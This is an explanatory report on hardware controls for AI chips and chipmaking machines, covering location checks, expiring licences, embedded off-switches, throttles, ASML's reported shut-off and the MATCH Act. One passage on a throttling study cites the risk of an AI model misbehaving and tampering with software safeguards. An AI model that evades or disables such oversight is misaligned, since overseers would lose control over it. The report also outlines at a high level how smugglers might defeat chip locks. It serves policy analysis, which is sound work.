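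In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia agreed with him in private. According to Newsroom America, he said he had worked through the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, who responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, and Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

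Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company said it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool that verifies where their chips are, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia would be unlikely to require a method it thought infeasible. Calling such checks infeasible also fits badly with the bill, which accepts audits as a mechanism and asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law.

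The objection that location checks are untested is harder to dismiss. The customers who installed Fleet Intelligence while it was optional had no reason to trick the software, and nobody has published the results of an independent attempt to do so. According to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News, well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A method can be easy to run among willing customers and still fail against a smuggler, and the industry and its critics in Congress often seem to be discussing different parts of that problem.

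The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington group that opposes the Act, calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. It also warns that the mechanisms could create new security holes, and compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that would have let the government listen in on any phone that used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw in the system, and only one commercial phone included the chip.

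The comparison is loose, because a reply that proves a chip's location does not give anyone access to the customer's data. But Blaze showed that someone with a Clipper device could use its encryption while preventing the government from listening. The weakness that hurt the government most was therefore one that let the owner keep the product and escape the control, and a smuggler would want the same from an AI chip.

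### What a location check misses

A smuggler can keep a chip offline so that it never responds to a location check. But some lawful data centres also stay offline for security, and chips in others go offline because of repairs or network faults, so a missing response is weak evidence that a particular chip was smuggled.

Many chips failing to report at once is stronger evidence of smuggling than one chip failing to report. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of Supermicro's servers went to China within a few weeks, which would be roughly 13,000 chips at around $40,000 each. If one customer's entire order failed to report, it would be easy to distinguish from scattered faults, and an inspector could go and check.

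This works only if someone knows which chips should be reporting. Without a record of exported chips, a chip that has never reported would go unnoticed. The Act would allow Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but would not require it to. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory.

**Chips whose keys have leaked.** Timing checks cannot detect a smuggled chip if someone has extracted its private key, because another device at the approved site can use the key to send a validly signed reply. The regulator would then be worse off than if the chip had stopped replying, since the record would show nothing wrong. If each chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the extraction for every chip, so the system's security depends on how expensive extraction is. Occasional inspections would still reveal the smuggling, because the chips would be missing from the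 building.

**Chips already abroad.** The Act applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it in a foreign country, so it would do nothing about the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had reached China by the end of 2025. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so smugglers who bought chips there might get them without any mechanism unless manufacturers used the same software everywhere.

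A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips, so a location check would find them all where they should be. The Act's opening assessment covers mechanisms to show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed", but its main requirement covers only diversion.

BIS issued separate rules on remote use in November 2026 to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to Martin. Nvidia says it is applying the rules worldwide and supports a law to give them a firmer basis. The rules depend on cloud companies finding out who their customers really are, and a signed reply from a chip does not contain that information.

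## Licences, throttles and off-switches on AI chips

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Since 2024 researchers have published several designs for AI chips that would stop or slow down unless they had permission to run. No company has announced an AI chip that works this way, so the evidence consists of papers, one simulation and a few related products.

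Most of the designs are permission locks. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. An owner can block messages to the chip but cannot produce a valid licence without the regulator's secret signing key.

### Licences that run out

CNAS and the research organisation RAND both published versions of this idea in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a security module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware and "operating license" were up to date. RAND called its version offline licensing, because the chip checks the licence itself and needs no constant connection.

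*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme for AI chips into three parts: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that measures the work, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could measure hours, electricity, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory.

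Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple version in detail. It counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace everything a chip does:

1. The regulator writes a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number, and signs it with a private key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, confirms that the file names that chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
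3. The chip records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and works normally while the allowance counts down.
4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or roughly a week of continuous running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is typical of an H100. The owner could request licences by email, so the scheme would also suit data centres that stay off the internet for security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that someone could also deliver renewals physically.

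The main attraction of this version is that it could be ready quickly. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chip makers could send it to chips already in use as a firmware update. Nvidia's published documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary features, since it checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks a return to older versions.

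The documents did not show how much protected memory the H100 had left for recording used licences. Petrie guessed tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 36 spare bits could accept monthly licences for three years, about as long as O'Gara and colleagues expect an AI chip to stay in service. Daily licences over the same period would need about 1,100 bits. The memory on existing chips may therefore limit how short licences can be.

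The owner must also agree to install a firmware update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of future export approvals or of the warranty, which would persuade a company that plans to buy more chips but not a smuggler who already has them. Petrie accepts that the design would be vulnerable to physical attack but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips, though nobody has published a test of this.

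A chip can be slowed rather than stopped when its licence lapses. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Someone who bought 10,000 smuggled chips would then have the equivalent of 100, and a training run that should take 12 days would take more than three years.

Intel's On Demand service already makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of its chips, so licensed hardware can work commercially. However, Intel's customers have little reason to attack their own processors. CNAS warns that makers do not usually design commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

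### Thousands of small locks

A lock in firmware depends on a few parts of the chip, so an attacker may need to defeat only one of them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the lock across the chip in thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a small but essential piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

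Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority, and the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The chip's results would be wrong even if only some of the blocks did this.

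Petrie aims to reverse the attacker's usual advantage of needing to find only one weakness. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging neighbouring circuits, then repeat the process on each additional chip. The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a billion-dollar budget trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a government with its own chip laboratories as a harder case.

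The security blocks in the main version contain only the authority's public key, built into the circuit, so an attacker would gain nothing by reading it. The blocks also avoid a weakness of tamper-responsive hardware, which may erase a chip's keys but leave it able to compute. A chip with security blocks could not compute without a fresh licence, whatever happened to its other keys.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate is too low, because designers of smart cards and payment terminals have had to add a good deal of circuitry to resist attacks. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

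Reliability is a bigger worry than size. Any flaw in a block's design would be in every copy, and could stop lawful chips or let unlawful ones run. Petrie expects chip makers to manage this risk with the methods they use for other components, and suggests mixing several block designs so that one weakness would not unlock the whole chip.

Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the authority would also have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop permanently, and a thief who obtained the key could keep all of them running. Petrie recommends storing backups of the key in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together.

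Owners may object to what the blocks send out. Each chip sends only about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, but random numbers look just like encrypted data. A company that isolates its data centre to protect its secrets could not tell by inspection whether anything else was leaving.

Petrie's design exists only as a paper. Nobody has reported making a chip with these blocks.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

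Both of Petrie's designs control only whether a chip may run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that could also enforce rules about what the chip does. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the check without making the device permanently useless, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

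The design puts an AI chip and its memory in a protected enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through this processor, which checks them against a set of signed rules. A rule might limit the number of operations used to train a model, or require a licence for very large training runs and leave everything else unrestricted. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system erases the keys and can also disable the AI chip permanently. It is separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

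Petrie and colleagues describe how the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at set intervals, for example every three months, and block the chip if the update is not installed. They also describe licences for particular activities that could expire.

When either lapses, the chip could fall back to a "baseline ruleset" instead of stopping. The baseline might allow any work on a small group of chips, or allow approved models to run on a group of any size. This would ease the always/never conflict familiar from nuclear weapons, because a hospital with eight chips could keep using them during a failure at the licensing office, while a cluster of 10,000 chips could not train a new model. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

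David Dalrymple, who conceived the idea, originally wanted chips that enforced internationally agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, decided that the first versions could not achieve this, partly because a chip cannot detect bad intentions. If it is searching a program for security flaws, for instance, it cannot distinguish a user who plans to fix them from one who plans to exploit them. The group also thought that nobody could justify complete trust in a new device, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit and would need a record of where the chips were.

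FlexHEGs remain a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the work to take several years and expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but that an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole lock. Ansari also notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through another processor.

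Parts of the design already exist in products. Recent Nvidia chips have "confidential computing" features, which keep a customer's data encrypted and let the customer check what software is running. In 2025 several academic teams used physical access to defeat similar protections in leading server processors. Ansari notes that the makers of such features generally do not claim to protect against physical attacks. The features are designed mainly to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre, whereas a lock on a smuggled chip has to work against someone who physically controls the chip.

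### Slowing a chip by degrees

Ma and Forzani (2026) looked for ways to slow AI work without shutting down the whole chip in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. An AI chip spends much of its time moving data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, so restricting that movement slows it down. The Princeton team simulated an Nvidia A100 running parts of several well-known language models, then reduced the memory system's resources step by step.

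They settled on four controls. Three change the size, delay or data rate of the L2 cache, a store of data that the whole chip shares. The fourth limits how often each processing core can use its own fast memory. The strongest controls cut performance by about 80% at the most severe setting, which left one-eighth of the resource or multiplied the delay by eight. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

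Shrinking the L2 cache greatly slowed the first stage of a language model's work, when it reads the user's request, but hardly affected the second, when it writes the answer. Increasing the delay mainly slowed the second stage. Whoever controlled the chip could therefore slow one kind of work and spare the other, but would need at least two controls to slow both. The simulations covered running models, not training them, so they do not show how much the controls would hinder someone training a new model on smuggled chips.

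Ma and Forzani were worried about a different danger, an AI model that misbehaves while running on its lawful owner's computers and might tamper with any safeguard written in software. They assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the circuits on the chip, but a smuggler's engineers would try to do that. They leave open how the throttle would be triggered. One option they mention is a signed message from a trusted authority, a stop command that the chip's holder could try to block. The same circuits could instead serve as a permission lock, keeping the chip slow until it received a valid licence.

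Slowing a chip by mistake does less harm than stopping it, but the difference may be small in a large training run. Thousands of chips work in step and wait for the slowest, so one chip running at a fifth of its normal speed could slow all the others until the operator found and removed it.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold graphics cards with a built-in throttle to a mass market. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a card for video games that ran at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying up gaming cards during a shortage. Nvidia extended the limit to other models that spring under the name Lite Hash Rate, after the term for mining speed.

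The limit began to fail within weeks, when Nvidia mistakenly published a test version of its driver that removed it from the RTX 3060. In May 2022, a little over a year after the limit was introduced, NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, announced that its software could restore full speed on Lite Hash Rate cards. The limit lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

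Lite Hash Rate was a sales measure rather than a security system. Nvidia wanted miners to buy a separate line of cards it made for them, and a failure meant losing some sales and some goodwill among gamers. Nvidia had no reason to spend as much on the limit as a government might spend to keep computing power from a rival.

The limit also had to detect mining without affecting games, so miners could try to disguise their work. Petrie points out that a licence avoids this problem because it covers everything the chip does. The limit did not need renewing either, so once an owner had bypassed it, no authority could withhold anything from the card.

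Two weaknesses of the mining limit could recur in AI chips. One is that a maker can undo its own lock with one careless release, and Petrie warns that a flawed version of the firmware could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners never installed the correction. The other is that software is easy to copy. Miners could all download the same program instead of defeating the limit separately on each card. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design are meant to prevent this.

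### Years before locked chips are common

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of controlling AI computing in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. Ansari describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". The ratings most relevant to disabling chips are:

| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company closes a customer's account | Currently deployable |
| Software estimates a chip's location from reply times | Near-term |
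| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires research and development |
| Remote disablement or slowing | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Limits, built into chips, on how they connect to each other | Speculative |

A control rated "requires research and development" is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari relied on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so a chip maker may have got further in private. Ma and Forzani published their simulation three months later, but it is not a working prototype.

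CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop sufficiently secure hardware. Ansari reports an estimate that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread. On these estimates, if work began in January 2027, locked chips would be common between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

The stock of chips without locks would keep growing while developers worked on the locks. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate it would be about 3.5 times as large after 18 months and 28 times after four years, all of it without locks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in controls that makers can add to chips already in use.

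The same growth would later help the regulator. If every new chip had a lock and the doubling continued, the older chips would make up half of all computing power after ten months and less than 4% after four years. But they would still exist, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to seek them out.

Locks on AI chips also don't have to last long, because the chips soon become outdated. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that attackers will have to start again every two or three years if chipmakers fix each generation's weaknesses in the next. An attack that took four years to develop would then mostly unlock chips that few people still wanted.

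### Wrongful stops and late stops in a fleet of 100,000

A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between short and long licences. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips that each renew their licence monthly, and one renewal in 10,000 fails and wrongly stops the chip. The fleet makes 1.2 million renewals a year, so 120 lawful chips stop each year.

Now suppose that someone diverts one of the chips and the authority refuses its next renewal. The diversion could happen at any point in the 30 days of the licence, so on average the chip has 15 days left to run. Other licence lengths give these results:

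| Licence length | Lawful chips stopped each year | Average running time after diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 40 | 45 days |
| One month | 120 | 15 days |
| One week | 520 | 3.5 days |
| One day | 3,650 | 12 hours |

Halving the length of a chip's licence doubles the number of wrongful stops and halves the time a diverted chip keeps running. The only way to reduce both is to make renewals fail less often.

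Losing 120 chips out of 100,000 could still be disruptive, depending on how the company uses them. If it runs ten training jobs of 10,000 chips each, monthly licences would interrupt each job about once a month, and daily licences about once a day. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about false tamper alarms.

A monthly licence is probably short enough to deter smuggling. A chip diverted when new would run for 15 days, about 1.4% of a three-year life. Daily licences would cut that to almost nothing, but would wrongly stop about 3,500 more lawful chips every year. Even with a 90-day licence, the buyer would get only 4% of the chip's life.

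Petrie also wants regulators to be able to halt chips in an emergency, for example after discovering that a new kind of AI model is dangerous. If regulators stopped renewing monthly licences that day, half the fleet would still be running 15 days later. The licence length that suits export control may therefore be much too long for emergencies.

Renewing licences early would reduce wrongful stops but let diverted chips run for longer. If chips renewed a 30-day licence ten days before it expired, a diverted chip would run for 20 days on average instead of 15.

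In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip loses its allowance whenever it is switched off. Smugglers would normally have to unplug a chip to move it, so it would arrive unable to work. But a lawful data centre would also need new licences for every chip after a power failure, and a storm that cut its electricity might cut its communications too.

The example assumes that renewals fail independently, one chip at a time. A faulty firmware update or a failure at the licensing office could stop the entire fleet at once. One such event would stop as many chips as more than 800 years of independent failures, so an operator deciding whether to accept licensed chips has more reason to ask about the authority's backups than about the error rate.

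The 15-day figure also holds only if the authority knows about the diversion before the next renewal. If a front company keeps applying in its own name, the chip will keep receiving licences. If the authority took six months to discover the fraud, the chip would run for about 197 days with monthly licences and 183 with daily ones. Finding the diversion a month sooner would therefore cut the running time by more than switching from monthly to daily licences.

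Petrie and colleagues describe how a chip could restrict itself whenever it failed to confirm, through a trusted server nearby, that it was in a permitted place. The chip would respond to a move without anyone having to notice or investigate it, but a long enough network fault would also trigger the restriction.

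## Disabling chip-making tools

Locks on AI chips are still only designs, but ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, can reportedly already switch off some of its machines. Its lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres and are called immersion machines because a layer of water between the lens and the silicon sharpens the image.

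Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses ASML's EUV machines to make the AI chips that Nvidia designs. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion could give China EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China.

### What ASML reportedly told the Dutch government

In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing only anonymous sources, reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. In the South China Morning Post's shorter version of the story, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, two people said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely. These two were describing what ASML had told officials, not a shutdown they had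 seen.

The people who described ASML's reassurance also said that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion to assess the risks. The story does not mention anyone trying to shut down a machine. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and three parts of the US government did not respond. *Chip wars* (2024), an article in The Next Web, called it uncertain whether ASML could disable its machines remotely, and ASML declined to comment to that publication too. The article also said a kill switch might well be hidden in ASML's millions of lines of code, but the amount of code is not evidence that it contains one.

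No public source describes how the shut-off works or records a test of it. In the longer version of the story, in the Bangkok Post, Bloomberg's sources said only that ASML could force it remotely as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. That sounds like a stop command, which must arrive while the machine is still connected. An invader might cut Taiwan's communications in the first hours, so ASML would have to act early. A broken connection would matter less if TSMC's staff could also disable the machines from inside the factory, and according to the story, both companies have ways to disable them.

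Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already hinted at the same outcome in an interview with CNN. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, adding that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". He was not necessarily referring to a remote switch, since Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

### Why the machines need their maker

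Unlike a stolen harvester or a smuggled AI chip, an EUV machine needs a steady supply of parts, software updates and skilled engineers. Anyone who captured one would have to find their own source of all three, even after defeating a lock.

The machines are also few and easy to trace. Each is about the size of a city bus and sells for more than €200 million, and ASML had shipped just over 200 of them by May 2024. ASML installs them, so it knows where each one is and who runs it. A regulator would find it much harder to track millions of AI chips. A lock that disables a machine when it is moved, like those fitted to machine tools, would add little, because an invader would probably run the machines without moving them.

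If a shut-off wrongly stopped 1% of 200 EUV machines, it would stop only two. But losing even one could delay a large share of a factory's output, because a factory has few of these machines and sends its most advanced chips through them repeatedly.

ASML offers some customers, including TSMC according to Bloomberg, joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their own machines' systems. An occupier that could persuade or force TSMC's engineers to work would gain some of their skill, but not a supply of new parts. It could strip some machines to keep others running, as Iran did with its F-14s. But chip factories run day and night, so they would use up spare parts much faster than an air force that can choose when to fly.

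A switch, if one exists, could stop production at once, though skilled engineers might eventually defeat it. A loss of support would take effect only as parts wore out and stocks ran down, but it would be harder to overcome.

### When American engineers left Chinese factories

The United States has tried withdrawing support from working chip factories. Its October 2022 export rules required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, had paused support for machines at YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, and were temporarily withdrawing staff.

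Advanced production in China continued. In 2023 Huawei released a smartphone whose main chip was made by SMIC, using older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers, according to Bloomberg. Because SMIC is a different company, the phone does not show how YMTC was coping. But YMTC was still one of China's two dominant memory makers in spring 2026, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

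The withdrawal was far from complete, however. The rule applied to Americans, and much of the equipment came from Dutch and Japanese companies with staff of other nationalities. CSIS reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments also took steps, often discreetly, to limit what their toolmakers supplied and serviced at advanced Chinese factories. Even so, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that both allied and American servicing was continuing in October 2026. The episode shows that a factory can survive a partial loss of support, but it is little evidence of whether one could survive a complete loss.

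China has made limited progress in replacing imported lithography machines. It relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, by Chiu's count, and CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography companies meet only about 1% of the country's needs. In December 2025 Beijing began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. A Chinese-built immersion machine might reach leading chipmakers by the end of 2026, though Chiu says the design is not yet ready for production.

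These figures cover only new machines. Repairing an old machine is usually easier than building a replacement, so Chinese engineers may have taken over much more than 1% of the servicing. CSIS nevertheless expects that output at YMTC and CXMT, the other large memory maker, would fall if ASML suddenly stopped selling or servicing machines. If CSIS is right, four years of partial restrictions have not made the Chinese factories independent of ASML.

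### The MATCH Act

Congress has been considering a much broader withdrawal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the MATCH Act, would push allies to copy American restrictions on chip-making tools. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it with members of both parties on April 2, 2026.

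The original text would have banned sales of certain machines to anywhere in China, including all DUV immersion machines regardless of performance. It would also have cut off equipment and servicing to factories that make advanced chips or have ties to particular Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Foreign-owned plants already operating in China, such as Samsung's, would have been exempt.

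Supporters of the bill want to close the gap between American and allied rules. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, says Beijing "easily bypasses" restrictions on individual companies by using fronts. He also argues that American toolmakers face tighter limits than their foreign competitors.

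The bill would define servicing broadly, to include repairs, calibration, training and software updates, whether done in the factory or remotely, and even sharing good maintenance practice.

Allies would have a fixed period to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the US government would have to apply its own controls to their companies' machines. The bill's claimed authority rests on the American technology in those machines, and it would cover any foreign machine with more than "zero percent" controlled American content, or with chips that American technology probably helped to make. Officials could also restrict the American components that foreign toolmakers need. The US government could therefore use ASML's dependence on American suppliers to exploit Chinese factories' dependence on ASML.

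The bill's terms have changed during its passage. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), with amendments by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to BillTrack50. House and Senate negotiators later settled on another version for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described its main terms on December 4.

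| Version | Time for allies to align | Servicing at listed Chinese factories |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, April 2 | 150 days | Licence required, and officials refuse applications |
| Committee text, April | 240 days | Licence required, with no explicit policy of refusal |
| Compromise described on December 4 | 150 days | US permission required |

If the president signed the compromise at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027.

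The change on servicing looks like a concession to ASML, and *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, calls it a limited gain for toolmakers. Its value depends on how officials decide the applications. Refusing all of them would have the same effect as a ban, while approving most would mean little more than a delay for Chinese factories. The committee text left the policy unclear. Its servicing rule stated none, but under a later clause officials were to certify that they reviewed servicing applications under "the same standard", which may mean the presumption of refusal that applied to equipment.

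A servicing licence works like a permission lock, but it restricts the engineer instead of the machine. If the US government does not reply to a licence application, nobody may do the repair. But the machine keeps running until something breaks, so a refusal takes effect at an unpredictable time.

In early December, it was unclear whether the bill would pass. According to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, it had looked unlikely to pass until the scandal over the chip-rental company Megaspeed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang briefly stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026).

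On December 3, Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put the MATCH Act in the defence bill. Days later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Objections from allies, China and ASML

The Dutch government is defending its right to set export limits more than the trade itself. It has kept EUV machines out of China, and it restricted some DUV machines in 2023. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December,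 according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for December 9 and 10.

Japan has similar interests because Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron all sell chip-making equipment. CSIS says Japan and the Netherlands prefer to agree controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export rules for goods with military uses, and cannot restrict tools outside its list on their own. The Dutch limits of 2023 suggest that this obstacle is less absolute than CSIS implies. CSIS argues more convincingly that new controls would need time-consuming legislation in both countries, and that Trump's treatment of allies has made it harder for their politicians to be seen obeying Washington.

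China opposes the bill and has ways to retaliate. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington said that arbitrary disruption of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, in 2025, China's retaliation interrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to stop production at factories in Mexico. European companies also suffered that year when China restricted exports of rare earths in a dispute with the United States.

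ASML has the most money at stake. China provided 27% of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Reiners says the original ban would also have prevented ASML from fulfilling its contracts to service machines it has already sold.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. Chiu argues that continued servicing speeds up China's progress towards its own machines. Both could be right, because a cut-off would give Chinese companies more reason and more money to develop alternatives, but would also take away working machines and expert help they need to do so. Restrictions are likely to reduce Chinese output over the next few years, but may produce a stronger competitor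 to ASML in ten years.

Reducing output at CXMT and YMTC would also raise costs for buyers elsewhere by worsening a worldwide memory shortage. AI data centres use large amounts of memory, and CSIS reports that memory prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Invasion and routine enforcement

TSMC, which owns the machines, would presumably want them disabled during an invasion. It would be on the same side as ASML, so nobody would have to hide a lock from the customer or force an update on it. They would use the switch once, and a few days' advantage might be enough to deny an invader working machines while stocks of spare parts lasted.

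It would be difficult to decide when to disable the machines. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and stopping its EUV machines because of a false alarm would stop much of that production. Nobody outside the companies knows how long a restart would take. Waiting for certainty could be as bad, because the connection might fail or soldiers might reach the factory first. Nuclear weapons pose the same always/never conflict. ASML and TSMC would need to agree in advance on what counts as an invasion and what to do in ambiguous cases such as a blockade.

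A remote shut-off would be much harder to use for routine enforcement in China. Bloomberg's sources described one only for EUV machines, and China has no EUV machines, so there is no public evidence that ASML could switch off the 343 DUV machines there. If it could, it would be acting against the owners, who could disconnect their machines after the first shutdown, and Beijing could retaliate against the Netherlands.

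Withholding service suits this purpose better. It needs no hidden feature, and officials can reverse it or apply it to some factories and not others. It can also work without stopping machines completely. If poor maintenance cut the share of time each DUV machine runs from 90% to 60% (invented figures), the 343 machines would do the work of about 229.

This approach is slow and uncertain because Chinese factories have had years of warning and can stockpile parts, train their own engineers and buy through intermediaries. The MATCH Act would give them months more notice. The bill's original text required officials who delayed the deadline to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling.

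Ending service could also make a remote shut-off impossible if the shut-off depends on the connection that ASML uses for servicing, as Bloomberg's sources suggested. It would also remove the engineers who visit the factory and may notice what it is making. CSIS similarly argues that the United States loses influence over China's chip industry as it reduces what China buys. A government that wants to be able to stop a factory in a crisis therefore has some reason to keep supporting it until then, even though that support helps the factory make better chips.

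## Who holds the switch and whether its use is believable

A shut-off that nobody uses can still change what people do if they expect someone to use it. Beijing has less to gain from invading Taiwan if it believes it would capture only disabled machines, and a smuggler's customer will pay less for a chip that is likely to stop working. Lawful buyers will also avoid a chip if they think the holder of the switch may use it against them.

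### Threats and assurances

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, analyzed such expectations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that a threat needs a promise to go with it. "One more step and I shoot" stops a person only if it carries the assurance "And if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

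A threat to disable a machine works only if the target believes that the holder of the switch can disable it, will do so if the target breaks the stated condition, and won't do so otherwise.

The reported shut-off for ASML's EUV machines shows how hard it can be to convince an adversary that a switch exists. All the public evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. A test would make the claim more convincing, but it might also show an invader how to prepare. Chinese planners can reasonably doubt that the switch exists, but every owner knows that the machines need ASML's parts and engineers. That dependence probably deters more than the rumoured switch does.

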